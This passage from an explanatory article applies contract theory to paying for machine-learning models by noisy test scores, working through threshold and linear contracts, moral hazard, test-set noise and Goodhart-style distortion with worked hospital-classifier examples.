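# Paying for measured model performance: incentive contracts based on a noisy test score

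## Buying a model by its test score

The buyer of a machine learning model can rarely watch the seller build it, but can test the finished model and let the price depend on the result. Contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with terms between parties who know different things, studies such agreements. In 2023 two groups of computer scientists applied the theory to firms that train a model for a client. Others have since extended it to companies that sell access to large language models.

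*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that hires a firm to build a triage classifier, a program that sorts arriving patients into those to admit and those to treat as outpatients. The firm needs patient records labelled with the right decision, and labelling costs money. More labelled records generally make a better classifier. But the hospital receives only the classifier, so it cannot tell whether the firm labelled all the records, labelled only some of them, or bought cheap labels full of mistakes.

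### The order of events

The hospital first announces a contract that fixes how much it will pay for each possible score. The firm then decides how many records to label, bears the cost, trains the classifier and hands it over. The hospital runs the classifier on a test set of *m* cases, counts the correct answers and pays the amount the contract sets for that count. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) also requires the hospital to commit to its test set beforehand and keep it from the firm until the classifier arrives, because a firm that had seen the test cases could simply supply the answers.

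A flat fee fails here because the firm earns more by doing a worse job. Suppose the firm can do a thorough job, labeling 10,000 records for $50,000 to produce a classifier that is right for 85% of patients, or a hasty one, labeling 1,000 records for $5,000 to produce a classifier that is right for 80%. With a flat fee of $100,000, the firm earns $50,000 from the thorough job and $95,000 from the hasty one. Doubling the fee does not help, because the hasty job still earns $45,000 more. A flat fee is the right contract only if the hospital is content with the hasty job. Holmström (2016) sets that case aside as uninteresting for this reason in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

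### What each side knows

Economists call the hospital the principal, which pays and wants good performance, and the firm the agent, which does the work and bears its cost. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to do less or cheaper work because the principal cannot see the work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes it as working less hard on someone else's project than on one's own.

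Buyers of AI services face the same problem. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, point out that a provider can silently pass a customer's requests to a cheaper model, and that the switch is hard to detect because model outputs vary randomly. In their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on practical tasks, switching from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cuts the cost by more than two thirds and lowers the success rate from 61% to 50%. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat effort as two unseen choices: which model to run and how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) to use on the task.

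Most current pricing does nothing to correct this. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that payment per token can reward wordiness, while a subscription can reward cutting costs at the expense of quality. They cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the tool's creator attributed partly to a default setting of medium effort. The episode shows how easily a provider can change a model's effort, but it is weak evidence of deliberate exploitation because the setting also made the tool faster. Velasevic and colleagues also cite reported declines in quality, but they only conjecture that providers would exploit their customers' ignorance.

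Moral hazard concerns what the agent does, while hidden information concerns what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as how hard the task is. If the classifier scores 74%, the hospital may not know whether the firm labelled too little data or 74% is close to the best anyone could achieve from the available records. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this ignorance can lead the hospital to offer too little or too much for a given accuracy. If it offers too little for a hard task, the firm would lose money, so it declines the job. If it offers too much for an easy task, the firm may collect less data than would serve the hospital best.

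The standard of comparison is the first-best, the outcome the principal could reach if effort and difficulty were both visible. The hospital would then name the number of records to label and pay exactly what they cost. If the agent does not mind risk, a textbook contract can also reach the first-best without the principal seeing effort. As Holmström explains in the lecture, the agent pays the principal a fixed sum up front and keeps the whole value of the result. The firm would in effect buy the triage project from the hospital. Few firms could do so, and most work on machine learning contracts therefore assumes limited liability, a cap on the agent's losses. This usually means that payments cannot be negative, so the hospital can withhold a reward but cannot fine the firm.

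Limited liability can leave the agent with a rent, meaning earnings beyond the cost of the work. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a simple example. An idle agent spends nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces a result equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. High effort costs 2 and produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. A principal who could see effort would ask for high effort, receive 6 on average, pay 2 and keep 4, which is the first-best.

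When effort is hidden, the best contract pays only for the result worth 7. Compared with moderate effort, high effort adds one third to the probability of that result and costs the agent one unit more, so the payment must be at least 3 for the agent to choose high effort. The agent then receives 2.5 on average for work that costs 2, earning a rent of 0.5, and the principal keeps 3.5.

### How noisy a test score is

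The hospital's difficulty would disappear if the score revealed effort exactly. It does not, because the score depends on which cases happen to be in the test set. If a classifier is right for a fraction *p* of all patients, and the hospital draws *m* test cases independently from those patients, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in *m* tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the score, its typical distance from *p*, is

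√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report this figure beside every right-or-wrong benchmark result. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.85, it works out as follows.

| Test cases (*m*) | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate range of 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.1 | 71% to 99% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 78% to 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 82.8% to 87.2% |
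| 10,000 | 0.36 | 84.3% to 85.7% |

Precision grows with the square root of the number of test cases, so a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many cases. The hospital cannot always solve this by using a larger test set. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that a hospital with a very large stock of labelled cases would do better to train a classifier on them itself.

On a test of 100 cases, the thorough firm's classifier (85% accurate) has about a 57% chance of getting at least 85 right, and the hasty firm's (80% accurate) has about a 13% chance. A score of 85 or more therefore favours the thorough firm but doesn't rule out the hasty one. With 1,000 cases, the hasty firm's classifier would score at least 85% in far fewer than one in a thousand tests.

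The formula seems to describe real tests fairly well. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) resampled the data for three classification tasks many times and found a spread of scores close to the binomial prediction. But the formula has two weaknesses that matter to a buyer, one of which appears in small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the usual error bars are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. This is partly because the buyer does not know *p* and must use the observed score instead. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.85 will get all 25 cases of a small test right about one time in sixty, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

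The other weakness is the assumption that the cases are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of dropping this assumption on a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the extra variants add little information. A hospital that tested its classifier on ten visits by each of ten patients would run the same risk of thinking its score much more precise than it was.

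There is also luck in the training. Two firms that label equally many records with equal care may happen to get more and less instructive ones, and so deliver classifiers of different quality. If *τ* is the standard deviation of true accuracy across such equally diligent attempts, the variance of the score is roughly

*τ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

A larger test set shrinks only the term that contains *m*. The luck in *τ* makes the hospital's classifier itself better or worse, so it is not an error in the score. But it still makes it harder to infer the firm's effort from the score, and a firm that labelled carelessly can blame an unlucky batch of records.

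Researchers disagree about whether scores vary more because of the draw of test cases or because of differences between training runs. Saig and colleagues found that the draw of test cases dominated in their data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite. It describes a project that fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. On a test of 1,000 items, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error. The two findings may both be right, since under the formula the draw of test cases matters less as *m* grows. But the second finding comes from one project, and *τ* probably has to be measured separately for each kind of model.

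### What pay should depend on

Given a score this imperfect, one might expect the hospital to do better by ignoring it. The classic answer is that it should not. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved what economists now call the informativeness principle: an additional signal can improve a contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the contract already uses. Write *x* for the result the parties already observe, *y* for the additional signal and *a* for the agent's effort. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors,

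*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

because then, once *x* is known, *y* no longer depends on effort.

In insurance, for example, if a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglar takes, the householder should pay a fixed deductible for each burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, whatever its size. For the hospital, a spot check of the firm's labels is informative, but a coin toss is not. Another firm's score on the same task is also informative, even though neither firm controls the other's work, because it helps the hospital tell whether a low score reflects a lazy firm or a hard problem.

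Economists were surprised to find that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value in a contract if it costs nothing to collect and use. Even a 25-case test is worth including on those terms. However, the value may be tiny, and the theorem gives no general measure of it. The theorem also assumes that the agent dislikes risk and that the principal can choose any payment rule. Holmström himself warned that an informative signal may not help when the parties restrict themselves to simple contracts. A later article, *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, shows that when the agent must also report honestly that a project is ready, whether a signal is worth using also depends on how severe the moral hazard is.

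The warning about simple contracts is the most relevant to buyers of models, because they are likely to sign such contracts. A threshold contract pays a fixed sum if the score reaches a set level and nothing otherwise. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score.

In either case, a hospital that has designed its contract well already knows that the firm will choose the thorough job, so in the model it learns nothing about effort from the score. Holmström remarks in his lecture that the best contract rewards and punishes as if the principal were a statistician weighing the evidence for high effort, although there is nothing left to infer. The payments have to follow the evidence because otherwise the firm would not choose the thorough job.

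### Noise and distortion

So far the hospital has wanted accuracy and tested for it. But a score often measures something slightly different from what the principal wants, and paying for the score then encourages raising it in ways that don't serve the principal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a statistical pattern is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

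A score can therefore be wrong in two ways. One is noise, which is random error that shrinks as the test set grows. If a test of 100 cases includes unusually many sprained ankles, which any classifier would correctly send home, the score will be too high. Another sample of 100 might make it too low. With 10,000 cases, these errors nearly cancel out.

Distortion is the gap between what the score rewards and what the principal values, and a larger test set does not reduce it. Suppose one arriving patient in twenty needs a hospital bed. A program that sends everybody home is then 95% accurate. With 10,000 test cases, the hospital would know that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points, but the program would still miss every patient who needed admission. A firm paid for accuracy has little reason to spend money on labelling the rare, dangerous cases. The remedy is a different score, perhaps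 one that counts a missed admission more heavily than an unnecessary one.

Distortion invites gaming, which means raising the score without a matching rise in what the principal values. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The same scandal could have happened even if the bank had counted the accounts perfectly. Distortion can also occur without dishonesty. When a score covers only some of an agent's duties, the others may suffer. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that can account for fixed wages even when good measures of output exist.

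### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether paying by test score works. Theory derives the best contract from assumptions about what the agent wants and what each side knows, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Calculations on recorded data use real scores, such as the accuracy that classifiers reached with different amounts of training data, but still assume that the agent maximises profit. Field studies follow people whose pay depends on test scores. They can reveal behaviour that theory did not predict, but the people studied, such as schoolteachers, may respond differently from a software firm. Experiments on AI systems train a system to raise a score and check whether the underlying quality rises too, but the system responds to a training signal and has no costs to recover or wages to spend. Observation of prize contests, leaderboards and pay-per-result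 contracts comes closest to the hospital's situation, but it seldom shows what the same buyer would have received under a different contract.

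## Theory: paying a fixed sum above a threshold score

In the model from Saig and colleagues' *Delegated Classification*, the firm chooses how many records to label from a list of training-set sizes, each costlier than the last. Chance affects both the training and the test, so each size *n* can lead to many scores *j* (the number of correct answers out of *m*), with probabilities *f*ₙ(*j*). The hospital and the firm both know these probabilities. The firm picks the size that maximises its expected payment minus its cost.

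The hospital has a fixed budget *B* and wants the most accurate classifier it can get. Unlike a typical principal, it puts no value on money left over. The firm's payment therefore can't exceed *B*, and limited liability means it can't fall below zero. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, showed that when a cap on payments hurts the principal, the resulting contract always pays exactly the cap over some range of results.

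Saig and colleagues solve the hospital's problem in two stages. For each training-set size, they find the contract with the smallest maximum payment among those that make the firm choose that size. The hospital then picks the most accurate classifier whose contract fits within its budget.

### Two levels of effort

Suppose first that the firm has only two options. Low effort costs *c*₁ and produces scores with probabilities *f*₁(*j*), while high effort costs *c*₂ and produces scores with probabilities *f*₂(*j*). If the contract pays *t*(*j*) for a score of *j*, the firm is willing to make the high effort when

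Σ *f*₂(*j*) *t*(*j*) − *c*₂ ≥ Σ *f*₁(*j*) *t*(*j*) − *c*₁,

which rearranges to

Σ [*f*₂(*j*) − *f*₁(*j*)] *t*(*j*) ≥ *c*₂ − *c*₁.

The left side is the extra pay that the firm expects from working hard, and the hospital wants to make it as large as its budget allows. Each score contributes to the sum separately. Paying for a score that is likelier under high effort raises the sum, so the hospital should pay the full *B* for it. Paying for a score that is likelier under low effort lowers the sum, so the hospital should pay nothing for it. The sum then equals *B* × *d*, where

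*d* = Σ max{*f*₂(*j*) − *f*₁(*j*), 0}.

This *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, a number from 0 to 1 that says how well one score can tell them apart. It is 0 when both levels of effort produce the same scores with the same probabilities, and 1 when no score can come from both. The hospital can therefore get high effort whenever *B* × *d* is at least *c*₂ − *c*₁, and the smallest budget that does so is

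*B* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*d*.

Saig and colleagues prove this theorem by linear-programming duality, but the argument above is enough for two actions. If the test separates the two effort levels perfectly, the hospital needs a budget equal only to the difference in their costs. As the score distributions become more similar, the required budget grows without limit. If low effort has a cost *c*₁, the hospital can add *c*₁ to every payment so that the firm never expects a loss from signing.

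### The contract as a statistical test

A statistician guessing the firm's effort from the score alone could mistake low effort for high (a false positive) or high effort for low (a false negative). The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the tests that best balance these two errors. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical form of the lemma, which caps the rate of false positives and finds the test that detects high effort most often. Saig and colleagues use a version that minimises the sum of the two error rates. The best test is then to guess high effort whenever the score is more likely under high effort than under low effort, and its error rates add up to 1 − *d*.

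That is the same rule as the hospital's. Dividing any contract's payments by *B* turns it into a test, in which full payment means "high effort", no payment means "low effort", and half payment means tossing a coin. The condition for the firm to work hard is then that the test's errors add up to no more than 1 − (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*B*. A smaller budget requires a more accurate test, so the contract with the smallest budget uses the most accurate test. Saig and colleagues also argue in the other direction, using their contract theorem to give a new proof of the lemma.

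### A worked example

Suppose the firm already owns a model that is right for 80% of patients and can supply it at no cost. Training a new model that is right for 85% would cost $20,000. If the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, each additional correct answer multiplies the ratio *f*₂(*j*)/*f*₁(*j*) by (0.85 × 0.20)/(0.80 × 0.15), or about 1.42. The ratio passes 1 when the score reaches 82.6%, so the hospital should pay for any score at or above that level. The exact binomial probabilities give the following contracts.

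| Test cases (*m*) | Correct answers needed | Old model passes | New model passes | Budget | Expected payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 85% | $400,000 | $340,000 | $320,000 |
| 25 | 21 | 42.1% | 68.2% | $76,500 | $52,200 | $32,200 |
| 100 | 83 | 27.1% | 76.3% | $40,600 | $31,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | 826 | 2.1% | 98.4% | $20,800 | $20,400 | $400 |

The distance *d* is the difference between the two pass rates. For the test of 100 cases it is 0.492, and $20,000 divided by 0.492 is about $40,600.

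The firm earns a rent because the old model might pass the test. At the smallest budget, the firm makes the same profit on average whether it trains the new model or hands over the old one. With 100 cases, the old model passes about 27% of the time and brings in $40,600 when it does, or $11,000 on average. The hospital must therefore leave the firm at least that much profit for training the new model.

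When the test is short, the budget is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of *m*, so going from 25 cases to 100 nearly halves it. As the test gets longer, adding cases saves less and less, because the budget cannot fall below the $20,000 that the work costs. The gap between the models affects the budget more than the length of the test does. If the new model were only 2.5 points better and still cost $20,000, the hospital would need about four times as many cases to keep the same budget.

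Noise in the test score can also stop a hospital from buying work that it could afford. A hospital with $30,000 to spend could pay for the training if it could watch the firm do it. With a test of 100 cases, no contract within that budget makes the firm train the new model, so the hospital gets the old one. The hospital would need a test of a little over 200 cases for such a contract to work.

The example leaves out luck in training. If careless work can produce a model as accurate as one produced by careful work, the budget stays above the cost of the work no matter how long the test is.

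It also treats test cases as free. Going from 100 cases to 1,000 cuts the expected payment by about $10,600, so it is worthwhile only if each extra case costs less than about $12. When going from 25 cases to 100, the hospital could pay up to about $280 for each extra case. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who looks at a cheap first evaluation before deciding whether to pay for a better one. A company that hires a model to fix bugs could check a few repairs first and run the larger set of tests only when the early results make it worthwhile. But the cost of evaluation can still equal the whole net gain from the work. In one of the paper's examples, high effort costs 1 and produces a result worth 2, but only an inspection costing 1 can reveal it, so the principal is left with nothing.

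### The largest payment and the average payment

The threshold of 83 minimises the most that the hospital might have to pay, but not necessarily what it pays on average. Saig and colleagues contrast the two aims, drawing on an earlier result that when a higher score is always stronger evidence of higher effort, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays only for the highest possible score.

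In the example, that means a perfect score. With 25 cases, the hospital would promise about $1.5 million for 25 correct answers. The new model would get all 25 right 1.7% of the time, so the hospital would pay about $25,600 on average, half as much as under the threshold contract. With 100 cases, the average payment falls to about $20,050, but the promised sum rises to $229 billion, and the new model has about one chance in 11 million of a perfect score. No hospital could credibly promise that much, and few firms would work on those terms.

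A hospital that cares about both quantities can choose a threshold in between. Raising the threshold from 83 to 85 correct answers out of 100 increases the budget from $40,600 to $45,500 but lowers the expected payment from $31,000 to $25,800, because the old model passes much less often. The stricter contract looks better for a buyer with an extra $4,900 available. The threshold in the theorem is best only for a buyer with a hard limit on spending and no use for the savings.

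### More than two levels of effort

A real firm can choose among many training-set sizes, and the contract has to make the size the hospital wants the most profitable for the firm. This is easier when scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher scores are stronger evidence of greater effort. Formally, for any two levels of effort, the probability of a score under the higher level divided by its probability under the lower level rises with the score. Binomial scores have this property whenever more effort means higher accuracy.

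With two levels of effort, the property guarantees a threshold contract. The ratio rises with the score, so it crosses 1 only once, and the hospital pays for every score above that point. The guarantee fails with three levels, as a counterexample from Saig and colleagues shows. In their example, the test has 10 cases and the hospital wants high effort. Idleness costs 0 and gives an accuracy of 50%, moderate effort costs 0.45 and gives 65%, and high effort costs 1 and gives 80%.

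A threshold of 8 correct answers best separates high effort from moderate effort, and a budget of 1.32 would be enough to deter moderate effort. But high effort often falls short of 8, so the firm would still prefer to do nothing and save the whole cost unless the budget were at least 1.60. With a threshold of 7, a budget of 1.41 is enough to deter idleness, but moderate effort passes so often that the hospital needs 1.51 to deter it. The best contract combines the two thresholds, paying 1.1 for 7 correct answers and 1.46 for 8 or more, and saves about 3% over the best single-threshold contract.

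Saig and colleagues rule out such cases with a concavity condition. At the threshold that best separates the target effort level from the next level down, each extra dollar of effort must raise the chance of passing by less than the dollar before. The counterexample violates this condition because moving from idleness to moderate effort raises the chance of passing by 0.46 per unit of cost, while moving from moderate to high effort raises it by 0.76.

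Under the condition, the hospital can ignore every option except the next level down. To deter an option with cost *c*ᵢ and pass rate *s*ᵢ, when the target has cost *c* and pass rate *s*, it needs a budget of

(*c* − *c*ᵢ)/(*s* − *s*ᵢ).

Diminishing returns make this ratio largest for the option closest to the target. A contract that deters that option therefore also deters all the options that require less effort, so the problem reduces to a choice between two actions, for which a threshold is best.

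Saig and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the error rate falls as a power of the training-set size and cost is proportional to size, but only if even the smallest training set on the list is large enough. For a curve they fitted to a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with 30 test cases, the pass rate shows diminishing returns only above about 2,000 training examples. Below that, each extra example raises the pass rate by more than the last as the classifier approaches the threshold. A firm can nearly always choose to do almost nothing, so a realistic list of options will often violate the condition. However, the proof doesn't require full concavity. It is enough that no lower-effort option requires a larger budget than the next level down, and in the paper's calculations on recorded learning curves, threshold contracts were usually optimal or close to it.

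Threshold contracts can be optimal again when the principal is uncertain about the firm's costs. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a principal who knows only an upper limit on how much the agent could save by cutting corners, and wants a contract that works for any costs within that limit. The monotone likelihood ratio property is then sufficient for a threshold contract to be optimal, because the principal has to allow for the largest saving from every option, including the one hardest to detect. Such a contract can require a much larger budget. In the three-level example with a limit of 1, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 8 and a budget of 2.40, compared with 1.46 when the hospital knows the costs.

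Without the monotone likelihood ratio property, even a simple contract becomes hard to find. An all-or-nothing contract pays either *B* or zero for each score, but the scores that earn *B* need not be the highest ones. A test with *m* cases allows 2^(*m*+1) such contracts, which is more than a billion billion for *m* = 60. Saig and colleagues prove that finding the one with the smallest budget is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

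The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a contract problem. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each variable becomes a score, and each clause becomes a way for the agent to shirk. Paying for a score corresponds to setting its variable to true, and a contract within a certain budget deters all shirking only if its payments satisfy every clause. An algorithm that found the cheapest all-or-nothing contract would therefore also solve the puzzle.

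This difficulty is unlikely to affect a hospital. It arises when payments must be all-or-nothing and the scores have no helpful order. If the hospital accepts graded payments, a standard linear program quickly finds the contract with the smallest budget. If it wants a threshold, it has at most *m* + 1 to try.

### A threshold out of reach

All these contracts rely on the hospital knowing what accuracy each level of effort would produce. Suppose the hospital has $50,000 to spend and a test of 100 cases, and the firm again chooses between its old model, which is free and right for 80% of patients, and a new one that costs $20,000 to train and is right for 85%. If the hospital requires 90 correct answers, the new model passes about 10% of the time and the old one almost never. Training the new model then raises the firm's expected payment by only about $4,700, which is less than the training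 cost, so the firm delivers the old model. The hospital gets lower accuracy than it would have with a lower target.

With this budget, the firm trains the new model only if the threshold lies between 81 and 85. Below 81 the old model passes too often, and above 85 the new model passes too rarely. At the minimum budget of $40,600, the only threshold that works is 83. A hospital that is unsure of its estimates should therefore budget more than the minimum, which includes no margin for error.

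Overestimating the accuracy that training will produce is usually worse than underestimating it, because the hospital can end up with no improvement instead of just overpaying. Suppose the hospital believes that $20,000 of training would produce a model with 90% accuracy. Under the theorem, it should then offer about $23,600 for 86 correct answers. But the training actually produces an 85% model. Training would therefore raise the firm's expected pay by only about $8,900, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't train the model. If the hospital instead expects 83%, it will offer about $66,200 for 82 correct answers. The firm does the training, and the hospital pays about $55,400 on average for work that it could have bought for $31,000. Saig and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations, where even slight overestimates led the firm to choose the smallest training set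 available.

The curve can be difficult to estimate, depending on the learning method. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, reports results across 72 datasets without feature scaling. Accuracy failed to rise steadily with more data in about 4% of cases for a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, but in 61% of cases for a version with a sigmoid kernel. A hospital that fitted a smooth rising curve to a few small training runs could easily set its threshold too high for a method like the second.

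### Other assumptions

The theorem assumes the firm cares only about its average profit. If the firm insists on a guaranteed minimum payment, the best contract adds that sum to every payment and raises the budget by the same amount. If the firm dislikes risk more generally, a threshold contract becomes less attractive, though Jeong and colleagues show that the best contract with two payment levels still depends on a likelihood-ratio test.

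Keeping the test set secret matters much more. If the firm obtains the test cases, the old model can pass as often as the new one, *d* falls to zero, and no budget is large enough to induce the improvement. Gaming the test has the same effect. A contract that depends only on the score can induce a given action only if no other action, or random mixture of actions, produces the same distribution of scores at lower cost. So if the firm can imitate the new model's scores with a trick that costs less than $20,000, the hospital cannot buy the real improvement at any price, and a longer test of the same kind would not help.

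The model also assumes a single test after an agreed amount of work, whereas a customer of an AI service can often leave at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can make an otherwise workable contract fail. If a customer pays for each successful task and leaves after the first success, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. In their benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 costs about 2.75 times as much per success as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the provider would use Sonnet however large the payment was. A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes fails when the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid.

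Their solution applies the same budget formula to the worst case. For each rule the customer might use to decide when to leave, they divide the cost gap by the total variation distance between the records the two models would produce up to that point. The budget is the largest of these ratios. The contract pays it in full if, when the customer leaves, the record is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. This protects against any leaving rule in the set considered, but it may be expensive if real customers leave for reasons unrelated to the provider's incentives.

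The assumption that most favors threshold contracts is that effort comes in a few separate levels. In the worked example, a test of 1,000 cases almost eliminates the rent because the firm can offer nothing between 80% and 85%. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) shows that, as the principal's data grow, contracts with two payment levels approach the first-best as fast as any contract can. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this result depends on discrete effort, for which the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

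Liu and colleagues study a company that pays people to label data and checks *n* of their labels, where workers can vary their quality continuously. A worker can then always cut quality by an amount too small for the checks to detect. The shortfall under a two-level contract now shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), while under a linear contract it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Checking a hundred times as many labels cuts the linear contract's shortfall by a factor of 100, but the two-level contract's by little more than 10. These rates describe large samples and don't determine which contract is better for a test of 100 cases. But a firm that can reduce its labeling one record at a time is closer to the continuous case than to a choice between two models.

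## Theory: paying in proportion to the score

A linear contract pays the firm the same amount for every correct answer, so better work always earns it more, whatever its score. The hospital therefore needs less foresight than it would with a threshold contract.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a firm that can label any number of records *n*. They assume that the expected accuracy of its classifier is

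1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*^*p*.

Here *θ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, *d* is larger for more complex models, and *p* determines how fast the error falls as data are added. Each record costs the firm *α*. The hospital's payoff is the classifier's accuracy minus *β* times the payment, so, unlike the buyer with a fixed budget, it cares about every dollar it spends.

If the hospital pays *k* times the score, the firm's expected profit is

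*k*(1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*^*p*) − *αn*.

One more record raises the expected payment by about *kdp*/*n*^(*p*+1) and costs *α*. The firm goes on labelling until the two are equal, which happens at

*n* = (*kdp*/*α*)^(1/(*p*+1)).

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the test set. The average score equals the classifier's true accuracy whether the test has one case or a million, and only that average affects the average payment to the firm. If the firm cares only about its average profit, paying $250,000 if the classifier is right about one patient therefore gives it the same incentive to label records as paying $250 for each correct answer out of 1,000. The size of the test set does matter under a threshold contract, because the chance of passing depends on the whole spread of scores.

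The task's difficulty *θ* doesn't appear in the formula either. A harder task lowers the firm's pay by the same amount no matter how many records the firm labels, so difficulty doesn't change how much one more record adds to that pay.

### A guaranteed share of the first-best

The first-best number of records is (*dp*/*αβ*)^(1/(*p*+1)). A linear contract with a slope of 1/*β* makes the firm choose this number, but it also gives the firm the whole value of the classifier. With a lower slope, the classifier is slightly worse, but the hospital keeps a larger share of its value.

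Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a slope of

1/(*β*(*p* + 1)^((*p*+1)/*p*))

leaves the hospital with at least 1 − 1/(*p* + 1)^((*p*+1)/*p*) of its first-best payoff. That is 75% when *p* is 1 and 70% when *p* is 1/2, and it never falls below 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. To set this slope, the hospital needs to know *p* and its own valuation *β*, but not the firm's costs or the difficulty of the task.

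The guarantee holds as long as records are cheap enough for the firm to make a profit. For *p* = 1, this means *α* is at most (1 − *θ*)²/(16*βd*). If records cost more than that, the hospital has to raise the slope until the firm breaks even, which does require knowing the costs and the difficulty.

To illustrate the guarantee's value, suppose *p*, *d* and *β* are all 1, *θ* is 0.05 and *α* is 0.0001. If perfect accuracy is worth $1 million to the hospital, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 and each record costs $100.

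| Contract | Records | Accuracy | Cost of the work | Payment | Hospital keeps | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 100 | 94% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $930,000 | 100% |
| Slope 1/4 | 50 | 93% | $5,000 | $232,500 | $697,500 | 75% |
| Slope 0.03 | 17 | 89.2% | $1,700 | $26,800 | $865,500 | 93% |

The theorem's slope of 1/4 produces a good classifier, but the hospital pays $232,500 for work that costs $5,000. Most of that money is for accuracy that took almost no effort. Ten records, costing $1,000, would already give an accuracy of 85%, and the hospital would pay a quarter of its value, $212,500. The other 40 records earn the firm only another $20,000.

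A slope near 0.03 is much better for the hospital, even though the firm labels only 17 records. But the hospital can find that slope only if it knows what a record costs. If each record cost $10,000, the firm would reject a slope of 0.03 because it could not cover its costs, while a slope of 1/4 would still give the hospital 75% of the first-best.

For some costs, the best linear contract achieves only 75%. In this example, that happens when a record costs about $36,100. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every *p*, using a test with no noise. The shortfall comes from paying for every correct answer, starting with the first, and a longer test does not reduce it.

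### A free baseline

The problem is worse when the firm already has a decent model. In the earlier example, the firm could supply an 80% model at no cost or spend $20,000 to train an 85% one. For the extra five percentage points to earn the firm $20,000, a linear contract has to pay $400,000 for a perfect score. The hospital then pays $340,000 on average, regardless of the test's length. Under the threshold contract with 100 test cases, the hospital pays $31,000 for the same work.

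If perfect accuracy is worth $1 million, the improvement is worth only $50,000, so the hospital would rather pay nothing and take the old model. It would get no improvement but keep $800,000, or 96% of the first-best payoff of $830,000. A guaranteed share of the total payoff therefore ensures little improvement when much of the accuracy comes free. The theorem assumes no free baseline, since in its setting a firm that labels nothing delivers nothing useful.

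One fix is to pay only for correct answers above a baseline. With 100 test cases, paying about $5,600 for each correct answer above 80 is enough to get the firm to train the new model. The hospital pays about $28,900 on average, slightly less than under the threshold contract, but could pay up to $112,000. This method requires the hospital to know the baseline and the test to have enough cases. With one test case and no negative payments, the hospital can only pay for a right answer, so it cannot subtract a baseline.

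Outside this model, linear contracts can do much worse. Dütting and colleagues describe a family of problems in which an agent has n possible actions and the best contract earns the principal nearly n times as much as the best linear one. In these problems, rewards and costs must both vary very widely, which is rare with accuracy scores. In the survey's example with idle, moderate and high effort, the best linear contract pays the agent half the result and leaves the principal 3, compared with 3.5 under the best contract overall.

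### A choice between models

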